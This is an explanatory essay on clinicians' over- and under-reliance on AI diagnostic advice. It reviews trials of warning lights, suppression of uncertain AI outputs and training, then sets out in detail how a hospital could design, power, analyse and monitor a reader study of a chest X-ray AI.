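Qazi and colleagues tested one way to correct physicians' reliance on AI in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomized trial posted in June 2026. Seventy-two physicians, all trained in using AI, worked through six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained serious planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Each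 rating was the average of three ratings by language models from different families.

The group with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9). Qazi and colleagues call the warnings a nudge, a change in presentation that steers people without restricting their choices. The accuracy statement fits that description, but the traffic light also gives the physician three other AI models' assessments of the recommendation. Even a physician with no automation bias would benefit from that information.

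Suppose, as an invented example, that the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. Half of the trial's recommendations were wrong, so out of 100, the light would turn red for 40 wrong ones and 5 right ones. A person who knew nothing about medicine could then handle 85 of the 100 correctly by relying completely on automation, rejecting every red recommendation and accepting the rest.

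The trial's design cannot show whether physicians judged the recommendations better or relied on a second AI. Cases in which the light was wrong would be the most informative. If physicians who saw a false green light accepted more errors than physicians who saw no light, the warnings had shifted their over-reliance from one AI to another. A group that saw only the accuracy statement, or only a reminder to check, would also help, because neither identifies the wrong recommendations.

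The published result does not settle the other half of the test either. According to the trial's registration, the main question was whether the nudge would reduce uncritical acceptance of incorrect recommendations. The 7.6 points, however, are an average over all six vignettes, and the abstract does not separate those with planted errors from those without. At least three explanations fit:

- The physicians gained about 15 points on the three flawed recommendations and nothing on the sound ones.
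- They gained about 20 points on the flawed ones but lost 5 on the sound ones because the warnings made them too skeptical.
- They gained on both, because red lights discouraged bad advice and green lights encouraged good advice.

Only the first and third would pass. The third is plausible, since a green light gives a hesitant physician a reason to accept.

The warnings would probably work less well in a hospital. Researchers had inserted the errors into ChatGPT's output, so three other models had a good chance of spotting them. Models trained on similar text may share the errors that arise naturally, and the light would then be green for a wrong recommendation. Errors would also be rarer, which would raise the share of false alarms. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations were wrong, the hypothetical light would turn red for 40 of them and for 95 correct ones, so about 70% of red lights would be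 false alarms. Physicians who obeyed it would reject those 95 correct recommendations, and others might learn to ignore it.

### Hiding the AI's doubtful answers

If clinicians cannot easily disregard doubtful AI advice, a hospital could withhold it. In *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023) worked out how to withhold such advice about tears of the knee's anterior cruciate ligament. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals judged the ligament in 200 MRI scans with and without AI, in random order and 14 days apart.

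The AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. It was right in about 91% of cases itself, so the clinicians with AI did better than either alone, which few of the experiments above achieved. Because every clinician also read every scan unaided, the published percentages yield both reliance rates:

- Clinicians gave up a correct answer in 132 of roughly 556 readings in which they had been right and the AI was wrong, an over-reliance rate of about 24%.
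- They failed to correct a wrong answer in roughly 24 of 857 readings in which the AI was right, an under-reliance rate of about 3%.

Some of the 132 changes may have happened by chance. In about 64 other readings, clinicians changed a wrong answer to a right one even though the AI was wrong, so their answers evidently varied between sessions anyway.

Before the test, the researchers showed these clinicians examples of correct and incorrect AI diagnoses and warned them not to rely on the AI completely, especially when its confidence was low. A colored indicator on the screen showed that confidence. The AI still misled the clinicians most often in a range where its stated confidence was only 25%. When researchers interviewed 20 of them afterwards, all denied that the AI had misled them.

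Wang and colleagues looked for the range of AI outputs in which showing the answer did more harm than good. The AI gave each scan a probability of a tear, from 0 to 1. For each value, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate how likely the AI was to correct a clinician's mistake and how likely it was to cause one. Between about 0.10 and 0.88, the AI was more likely to cause a mistake than to correct one. Their strategy hides the AI's answer in that range and lets clinicians decide alone.

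Sixteen of the 200 scans fell within it. The researchers estimated the result by replacing the clinicians' answers on those 16 scans with the ones they had given without AI, rather than by asking them to read the scans again.

| Of 8,000 readings | AI always shown | Doubtful answers hidden (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers abandoned after wrong advice | 132 | 77 |
| Wrong answers corrected after right advice | 833 | 806 |
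| All mistakes | 290 | 265 |

Strictly, the strategy fails the test because clinicians lose 27 corrections. But they also avoid 55 mistakes, which is a net benefit if missed tears and false alarms matter about equally. The overall gain is small, from 96.4% to 96.7%, because the AI was seldom in the doubtful range. In 77 of the 132 misleading cases, the AI was confidently wrong, so no rule that hides uncertain answers could have helped.

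The real gain could be smaller still. The researchers chose the range and estimated its benefit on the same 200 scans, and a range fitted to one set of scans will usually do worse on another. Clinicians would also notice when the AI's answer is missing. They might assume the scan is difficult and examine it more closely, or they might trust the remaining answers more once they learn that the doubtful ones are removed.

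*Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern about trust. The study tested a broader version of the idea on emergency department records from two US hospital systems, using a second model to identify predictions likely to be wrong or uncertain. The patients and the doctors' original decisions were real, but a computer program simulated how doctors would respond to the AI. The simulated doctors always accepted warnings about certain high-risk patients, such as the elderly, accepted other warnings 20% of the time, and never accepted reassurance.

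Hiding the AI's doubtful predictions helped when doctors were better than the AI at the task, but not when the AI was better. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, doctors were better than a realistic AI at discharge decisions. Their area under the curve was 0.905 when they worked alone, 0.814 when they saw every prediction, and between 0.905 and 0.914 when doubtful predictions were hidden. The AI was better at triage, where showing doctors every prediction raised their score from 0.772 to 0.796 and hiding doubtful ones removed at least half of that gain.

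The program's rules determined how often the simulated doctors deferred, so these figures are not evidence of how real doctors would behave. They show why a range that works for one group may not suit another. In Wang and colleagues' data, the harmful range differed between experts (about 0.03 to 0.79) and clinicians without sports medicine training (0.13 to 0.89). Brown and colleagues also warn that a hospital could hide predictions mainly for one group of patients, who would then lose the benefit of the AI. That did not happen in most of their simulations, but it would be easy to miss in an average.

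### What training alone has achieved

People propose training more readily than any other remedy, but it has the least evidence behind it. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, a review of earlier reviews, found four that proposed education or training. The reviews generally recommended remedies without pooling evidence on whether they worked.

The trials above show that training alone does not fully correct reliance. Planted errors still affected the trained physicians in Qazi and colleagues' first trial. The physicians in the later trial were also trained, but the traffic light and accuracy statement still improved their performance. The knee clinicians had seen examples of the AI's mistakes before they started. None of these experiments had an untrained group, so the benefit of training remains unknown.

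Studies of training have mostly compared one kind with another or tried out a course. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust* describes a simulation in which radiologists assessed lung nodules on CT scans after either an informative tutorial or a reflective one. This design can show which tutorial is better, but not whether either is better than none. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students attended a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then practised diagnosis with a chatbot. Because the students received both the lecture and the practice, the pilot cannot isolate the effect of the lecture.

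The content of a course could matter as much as its length. A lecture full of AI failures may teach clinicians to reject more advice, whether right or wrong, which would reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. Practice on a mix of correct and incorrect AI recommendations, with the answer revealed after each case, gives clinicians a chance to learn to tell them apart. But the nurses and physicians in Choudhury and colleagues' study received this kind of feedback for 21 cases, and they accepted later wrong recommendations no less often than the first.

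## How to design a reader study that measures both biases

Few research teams design their studies to measure how clinicians respond to both correct and incorrect AI advice. *Artificial Intelligence in Endoscopic Ultrasonography for Gastrointestinal Subepithelial Lesions* (Merola, Sosa-Valencia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 studies of AI for ultrasound images of growths in the gut wall. None was designed to test whether a wrong suggestion can lead a clinician to change a correct reading.

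Suppose a hospital wants to measure both biases in a reader study before its emergency doctors start using an AI system that marks collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. On X-rays from the hospital's archive, the AI catches 90% of collapsed lungs and correctly clears 90% of patients without one. The hospital and the figures are invented, but any reader study involves the same choices.

### The two contrasts

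Each doctor reads the same X-rays with and without the AI. The researchers then calculate two differences:

- Benefit of right suggestions (*b*) = accuracy with AI − unaided accuracy, on X-rays where the AI is right
- Harm of wrong suggestions (*h*) = unaided accuracy − accuracy with AI, on X-rays where the AI is wrong

If the doctors improve from 85% to 95% when the AI is right and drop from 80% to 50% when it is wrong, *b* is 10 percentage points and *h* is 30.

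The same figures give net versions of the two reliance rates. When the suggestions were right, doctors could have gained the 15 points they missed alone but gained only 10, so under-reliance is 5 ÷ 15, or 33%. When the suggestions were wrong, doctors lost 30 of the 80 points they would have scored alone, so over-reliance is 30 ÷ 80, or 38%. A small *b* does not by itself show under-reliance, because doctors who are right 98% of the time alone can gain only 2 points.

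If the researchers skipped the unaided readings, as Dratsch and colleagues did in their mammography study, they would have only the 95% and the 50%. Two very different groups of doctors could produce those scores:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| With AI, suggestion right | 95% | 95% |
| With AI, suggestion wrong | 50% | 50% |
| Unaided, on the X-rays the AI gets right | 85% | 80% |
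| Unaided, on the X-rays the AI gets wrong | 80% | 55% |
| *b* | 10 points | 15 points |
| *h* | 30 points | 5 points |

The AI badly misleads the first group. The second group simply finds the same X-rays hard that the AI does.

In an experiment outside medicine, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave people logic questions and advice from an AI that was wrong on four of every ten. When the AI was wrong, the people who also saw a language model's explanation did best, answering 47.5% of those questions correctly. But nobody answered the questions without AI, so the experiment cannot show whether the wrong advice did any harm.

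### Choosing the wrong suggestions

The researchers could plant errors or use natural ones, which are the mistakes this particular AI makes. With planted errors, they can show the same X-ray with right advice to one doctor and wrong advice to another, as in the vignette trials. The hospital uses natural errors because it wants to know about this AI. Planted errors might be better for studying how people respond to advice in general.

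*Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on testing software that marks possible abnormalities on scans, advises against choosing cases by how the software performed on them. The advice makes sense for a manufacturer that has to show an average benefit, since filling the test set with the AI's mistakes would distort the average. It matters less when researchers report results for right and wrong suggestions separately, but selecting only the most striking mistakes would still distort *h*.

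The hospital can follow the advice and still get enough errors. If it randomly draws 60 X-rays with a collapsed lung and 60 without, an AI that errs on 10% of each kind should produce about six misses and six false alarms. *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging* describes a similar approach, in which researchers sampled 250 brain scans so that the AI's accuracy on them closely matched its accuracy on the whole collection.

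The set needs both misses and false alarms because the AI might change doctors' general willingness to make the diagnosis. If it made them more willing, they would do worse on the false alarms and better on the missed collapses. Researchers would mistake this for harm if they included only false alarms, or for resistance to the AI if they included only misses. They also have to decide in advance how to score a doctor who reports a collapse in the wrong lung. The AI can make the same mistake, and a suggestion that correctly identifies a collapse but puts it in the wrong lung does not clearly belong in either contrast.

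### What the doctors know beforehand

Doctors who have never used the AI may ignore it at first, so some researchers begin with a few examples that build trust. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, readers first saw five scans on which the AI had correctly marked an aneurysm. The AI's marks were then false on half of the 20 test scans. An AI with that error rate would get five scans in a row right only about 3% of the time, so the examples made the AI look much more accurate than it was in the test.

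A fairer introduction would give the hospital's doctors 20 practice X-rays, including two that the AI got wrong, and then show them the correct answers. Two errors in 20 matches the AI's true error rate of 10%, and the doctors learn what its mistakes look like. None of the practice X-rays should appear in the test.

With natural errors, the researchers do not need to lie about where the suggestions come from. They can tell doctors how accurate the AI was on the archive and that collapsed lungs are more common in the test than in the emergency department. *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening* told its study readers that the set contained extra cancers but did not give the percentage. Doctors who knew that exactly half of the X-rays showed a collapse might keep count.

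The researchers can reasonably withhold that they are studying reliance, because doctors who knew this would probably look for the AI's mistakes. They should ask an ethics committee to approve this, and they should debrief the doctors afterwards, as in the simulation trials. They could also give each doctor a list of the X-rays on which the AI changed that doctor's answer from right to wrong.

### A first judgment or a separate session

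Researchers can collect the unaided reading just before showing the AI's suggestion or in a separate session. In a sequential design, the doctor records a judgment, sees the AI's output straight away and gives a final answer. Because the two answers come minutes apart, the AI is a likely reason for any difference between them.

A sequential design can also separate the effects of different parts of the AI's output. In another of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, 27 people solved visual puzzles, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation, and could revise their own answer after each. They were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after the AI's answer and 48.8% after the explanation. The explanation increased their confidence but not their accuracy.

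This design's weakness is that readers always give their final answer after a second look. *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection* reports an experiment in which six radiologists read each chest X-ray first without software and then with it. The researchers did not control for the repeated reading, so any improvement could come partly from looking again. The FDA is also concerned that readers who know help is coming may report too little on the first read, which would make the software look better than it is. It suggests withholding the software's output on a random share of cases and telling the reader so only after the first judgment.

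Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's marks may also change how doctors respond to them. The hospital's AI will show its marks as soon as the X-ray opens, so a study that delayed them would test a different way of working. The FDA's guidance likewise pairs sequential reading with software that acts as a second reader, and separate sessions with software that is available throughout. The hospital therefore chooses separate sessions.

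### Order and washout

When readers review the same cases in separate sessions, first without AI and then with it, an effect of the second reading could be mistaken for an effect of the AI. In *Comparative analysis of diagnostic performance in mammography*, four readers read every mammogram without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. Taib and colleagues' experiment used the same order.

Counterbalancing removes this problem by having half of the hospital's doctors start with the AI and half start without it. Suppose the AI's true effect is 6 points and any second session adds 4. Doctors who use the AI second appear to gain 10 points from it, those who use it first appear to gain 2, and the average is 6. The researchers could also have each doctor read half of the X-rays with the AI and half without it in the first session, then swap the halves in the second, as was done in the lung screening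 and aneurysm studies.

The FDA recommends a washout period of at least four weeks between sessions and asks for supporting data if researchers choose a different gap. Memory could affect the two orders differently, because a doctor who used the AI first might remember its mark on an unusual X-ray and use it in the unaided session, which would shrink *b* and *h*. To check, researchers can compare the two groups using only the first session, when nobody had seen the X-rays before. This comparison is less precise, but if it differs greatly from the full result, memory may have biased the full result.

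Separate sessions also make individual changes of mind harder to interpret, since doctors sometimes change their answers even without AI. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, asked five experienced readers to read the same mammograms twice under identical conditions. Agreement between the two readings was 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Random changes mostly cancel out in the averages *b* and *h* because they go in both directions, but they add to a count of "abandoned" correct answers. The hospital could ask each doctor to read 20 of the X-rays unaided a second time and use the number of changes as a baseline.

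### What counts as a right suggestion

The researchers need a reference standard, the best available evidence of whether each lung had collapsed. A CT scan taken soon after the X-ray would be a good one, but doctors order CT mainly for patients who are badly injured or hard to diagnose. A test set of only those patients would not represent the emergency department. For patients without a CT scan, two chest radiologists could use later X-rays and the medical record to decide whether the lung had collapsed. These radiologists should not be readers in the study or see the AI's output, because seeing it might make them more likely to agree with it.

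Even small errors in the reference standard substantially distort a measure of over-reliance. If the AI is wrong on 100 of 1,000 X-rays and the reference standard is wrong on a random 2%, the AI will seem to be wrong on 116. These include 98 of its real mistakes and 18 X-rays on which the AI was right and the reference standard was wrong. About one in six of the AI's apparent errors is therefore a correct reading, and a doctor who rightly accepts one will be counted as over-reliant.

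The radiologists should re-examine every X-ray on which the AI disagrees with the reference standard, and some on which the two agree, without knowing which is which. Rechecking only the disagreements could raise the AI's measured accuracy but not lower it, because cases where the AI and the reference standard are both wrong would go uncorrected.

### From two contrasts to a net effect

A test set with many errors can make a helpful AI look dangerous, as in the invented screening example earlier. To estimate the net effect in the hospital, the researchers must weight the two contrasts by *e*, the share of cases in which the AI is wrong there:

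Net change in accuracy = (1 − *e*) × *b* − *e* × *h*

Setting this to zero gives the break-even error rate:

*e* = *b* ÷ (*b* + *h*) = 10 ÷ (10 + 30) = 25%

The AI helps on balance if it is wrong less often than that. With the same *b* and *h*, the apparent verdict can be anything from a clear benefit to a clear harm:

| Share of wrong suggestions | Gain from right ones | Loss from wrong ones | Net change |
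|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5 points | 1.5 points | +8 points |
| 10% | 9 points | 3 points | +6 points |
| 25% | 7.5 points | 7.5 points | 0 |
| 50% | 5 points | 15 points | −10 points |

At its real error rate of 10%, the hospital's AI would raise accuracy by 6 points.

The hospital should do the calculation separately for patients with and without a collapsed lung. Among those with one, *e* is the share of collapses the AI misses, and the net change is in sensitivity. Among the others, *e* is the share of patients the AI falsely marks as having one, and the net change is in specificity. Averaging the two changes would hide a trade-off between missed collapses, which can kill, and false alarms, which usually lead to another scan.

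The formula can also weight mistakes that the AI causes more heavily than mistakes it prevents, which a hospital might want for legal or ethical reasons. If the hospital triples the weight of each lost correct answer, *h* becomes 90 and the break-even rate falls to 10%, so the AI would only break even.

The formula holds only if *b* and *h* stay the same when the error rate changes, but doctors may check an AI less closely when it seldom fails. A break-even rate from a study where the AI erred on 10% of cases is therefore a reasonable guide for an AI that errs on 5% or 15%, but a poor one for an AI that errs on 1%.

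### How many doctors and how many X-rays

The researchers want to be able to detect a harm half as large as the one in the example, a fall from 80% to 65% on X-rays where the AI is wrong. They choose the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size if it is real. The standard formula for comparing two percentages gives the number of decisions in each arm, with and without AI:

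(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.65 × 0.35) ÷ (0.80 − 0.65)² ≈ 135

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power.

This assumes 135 independent decisions, but 12 decisions by one doctor are not independent. A careful doctor will tend to get more of them right and a hasty one fewer. If the correlation between decisions by the same doctor is 0.1, the researchers must multiply the total by a "design effect":

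1 + (12 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.1

The study needs 135 × 2.1, or about 284, decisions per arm. At 12 decisions per doctor, that takes 24 doctors per arm. Separate groups would require 48 doctors, but the hospital's design uses the same 24 in both arms. Twenty-four is probably a cautious number because using the same doctors cancels out differences in their general skill.

Each additional X-ray per doctor adds less information than the one before. With a correlation of 0.1 between a doctor's decisions, 12 decisions carry as much information as about six independent ones, and even 1,000 would carry no more than ten. Studying only misses, with six per doctor, lowers the design effect to 1.5 but requires 34 doctors per arm.

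The AEA RCT Registry entry for Qazi and colleagues' first trial with planted errors lists a planned 25 physicians per arm and a minimum detectable difference of 8 points in the average score. Because half of the vignettes in the error group had sound advice, a difference of 8 points overall would require a difference of about 16 points on the flawed ones. The trial could therefore reliably detect only a large effect of bad advice.

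### Why 12 wrong suggestions are too few

The calculation so far treats the 12 X-rays as the only ones that matter. But the hospital wants to know about the AI's future mistakes, and these 12 are only a small sample of them. The share of clinicians fooled will vary from one wrong suggestion to another, from almost none to nearly all.

Suppose the true harm varies from one wrong suggestion to another with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 12 X-rays, the average harm is then uncertain by about ±11 points (1.96 × 20 ÷ √12), even if thousands of doctors read them. If the estimate is 30 points, the true average could be anywhere from about 19 to 41, and the break-even error rate from about 20% to 35%. Adding doctors would make the estimate more precise only for these 12 mistakes.

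Allowing for this variation also lowers the power of the hospital's study from 80% to about 48%. A better plan is to draw four different sets of 120 X-rays, with about 48 wrong suggestions across the four sets, and have six doctors read each set. No doctor does any extra work, but the power rises to about 69%, and a few more doctors per set would bring it back to 80%. The FDA notes that having every reader read every case gives the most power for a given number of cases. But here doctors' time is scarcer than archived X-rays, so spreading the doctors over more X-rays is better.

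### Analyzing the decisions

With 24 doctors and 120 X-rays each, the study produces 2,880 decisions with AI and 2,880 without. Researchers call this a multi-reader multi-case study. Because each doctor contributes many decisions and several doctors judge each X-ray, an analysis that treated every decision as independent would make the results look much more certain than they are.

A mixed model deals with both kinds of overlap. It estimates the average effects of the AI while allowing individual doctors and X-rays to differ from the average. For each decision:

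Log-odds of a correct answer = unaided average for this type of X-ray + effect of the AI (one value when it is right, another when it is wrong) + doctor's skill + X-ray's difficulty + doctor's own response to the AI + X-ray's own response to the AI

The first two terms provide the contrasts. In the example, the AI adds 1.21 to the log-odds when it is right (85% to 95%) and subtracts 1.39 when it is wrong (80% to 50%). The researchers should convert the results back into percentage points, since few doctors think in log-odds. Without the last term, the model doesn't allow for some wrong suggestions being far more misleading than others, and its confidence interval for *h* will be too narrow.

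The FDA recommends a measure based on the area under the curve as part of the main analysis, with sensitivity and specificity as secondary measures. The hospital should report these too, but an average over all 120 X-rays can be high even if the doctors perform badly on the 12 wrong suggestions, so the two contrasts should be its main results. The FDA also suggests that readers first make a yes-or-no decision and then rate how likely the disease is. The rating can show that a reader partly discounted the AI, even if this did not change the decision.

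The researchers should publish the analysis plan before they see any results. Otherwise they could try several definitions of a "wrong suggestion" and report the one that gives the clearest effect. They should also publish the individual decisions, with names removed. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a 2026 meta-analysis of studies on lung nodules, found that no included study had reported paired results for individual readers and cases, or the correlations within readers. Its confidence intervals are therefore probably too narrow.

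### The laboratory effect and the prevalence effect

Radiologists can read differently in an experiment than at work, as they did with the 758 mammograms described earlier. In *The "laboratory" effect* (Gur et al., 2008), nine radiologists read mammograms in an experiment, including some they had already read in the clinic. Their average performance was significantly better in the clinic, where they also differed less from one another.

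Soh and colleagues found a slight difference in the opposite direction among ten Australian readers, who each reread about 200 mammograms they had already reported in routine work. Their overall scores tended to be higher in the experiment, perhaps because they caught more cancers. Their answers agreed reasonably well with their original reports, but agreement was lowest for readers who did not have the women's earlier mammograms, which is a good reason to give readers everything they would have at work.

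The way Soh and colleagues chose the cancers could explain the higher scores. They aimed for each set to contain half cancers that the reader had caught in the clinic and half that the reader had missed. Anyone who misses a visible cancer has some chance of catching it next time, so sensitivity would tend to rise above 50% even if the setting made no difference. Five other readers caught 70% of the cancers in one of these sets.

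If an experiment makes doctors slightly better or worse both with and without AI, much of that change cancels out of *b* and *h*. But the unusual prevalence of disease in a test set could change how much doctors rely on the AI, and that effect does not cancel. The table compares the hospital's test set with an emergency department where 2% of patients who have a chest X-ray have a collapsed lung. The AI is equally accurate in both.

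| | Test set (50% collapsed) | Emergency department (2% collapsed) |
|---|---|---|
| Marked X-rays that show a collapse | 90% | 16% |
| Unmarked X-rays that show a collapse | 1 in 10 | 1 in 442 |

A doctor in the experiment has good reason to accept the marks and to keep searching unmarked X-rays. Doctors in the emergency department, as in breast screening, have much less reason to do either. The experiment may therefore understate how often doctors will dismiss correct marks and how often they will overlook a collapse that the AI missed. It may also overstate how often they will act on false marks.

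A realistic prevalence is impractical because a set with six AI misses would need about 3,000 X-rays. But the hospital could test whether prevalence matters by giving half of the doctors the same wrong suggestions among many more normal X-rays. If *h* for misses is clearly larger in that group, the main result underestimates omission errors.

### Reporting and regulatory guidance

Current guidance covers most of this design but not the two contrasts. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added or changed 18 items in an older list of what diagnostic studies should report. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* now has 40 numbered items. Authors should state, for example, who the intended users are, whether the people who set the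 reference standard knew the AI's results, and whether disease is as common in the data as in the intended population. No item requires clinicians' accuracy to be reported separately for right and wrong suggestions, so a paper could follow the whole checklist without showing how clinicians relied on the AI. Merola and colleagues come closer by recommending that reader trials report what happens when the reader and the AI disagree, and the consequences of wrong advice.

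The 2022 guideline DECIDE-AI covers the next stage, early clinical studies of AI decision support. It has 17 AI-specific items and ten general ones.

The FDA's 2022 guidance is the most detailed on reader studies, and the FDA still listed it as final in July 2026. It is not binding, and it does not cover software that sorts urgent cases or proposes a diagnosis. In a broader draft on AI devices from January 2025, the FDA warned that users may misinterpret AI output and may be unable to check it independently. For complex devices, it suggested clinical studies of how users interpret the output and what they then do. MedTech Dive reported in 2026 that the agency planned to finalize the draft. In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI was among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

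In January 2026, however, the FDA removed a discussion of automation bias from its guidance on which decision-support software counts as a medical device, according to Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026). Software that advises clinicians can now more easily avoid regulation as a device. Software that analyzes medical images still counts as a device, so the change would not affect the hospital's AI, but it might affect a chatbot that suggests diagnoses from a written history. Hospitals that buy such software may have to test for over-reliance themselves.

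### From the reader study to the emergency department

If the reader study goes well, the hospital can begin with silent running, in which the AI analyzes every new chest X-ray but doctors don't see its results. The hospital can then measure how often the AI is wrong on current patients and compare those error rates with the break-even rates. It can also measure how accurate doctors are without the AI, both on the X-rays the AI gets right and on those it gets wrong. A radiologist should review each disagreement between the AI and the treating doctor soon after the doctor decides, so that a patient whose collapsed lung only the AI noticed still gets treatment.

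After the hospital switches on the display, its software should record the AI's output, the time it appeared and the doctor's final decision. On a random sample of X-rays, it could hide the AI's marks until the doctor has entered a quick yes or no. Researchers can use these first judgments to calculate over-reliance and under-reliance in real work, without slowing doctors down on every patient.

Tracking how often doctors agree with the AI is not enough to measure both biases, because rising agreement could mean that they are learning to use good advice or that they have stopped checking it. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a trial run of such monitoring, in which readers reviewed chest X-rays with AI at ten points over three months. The researchers calculated that 18 X-rays per session would be enough to detect a moderate change in agreement. But if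 an AI is right 90% of the time, only about two of the 18 suggestions will be wrong, which is too few to tell whether readers are still checking.

Serious AI errors are also rare in routine work. At a prevalence of 2%, an AI that misses 10% of collapsed lungs will miss two in every 1,000 X-rays. Hospitals would need about 67,500 X-rays with the display off to collect 135 misses, and as many again with it on, so several hospitals would have to pool their records. They could also switch on the display at different times, in random order, so that hospitals still running the AI with the display off provide a comparison for those already using it.
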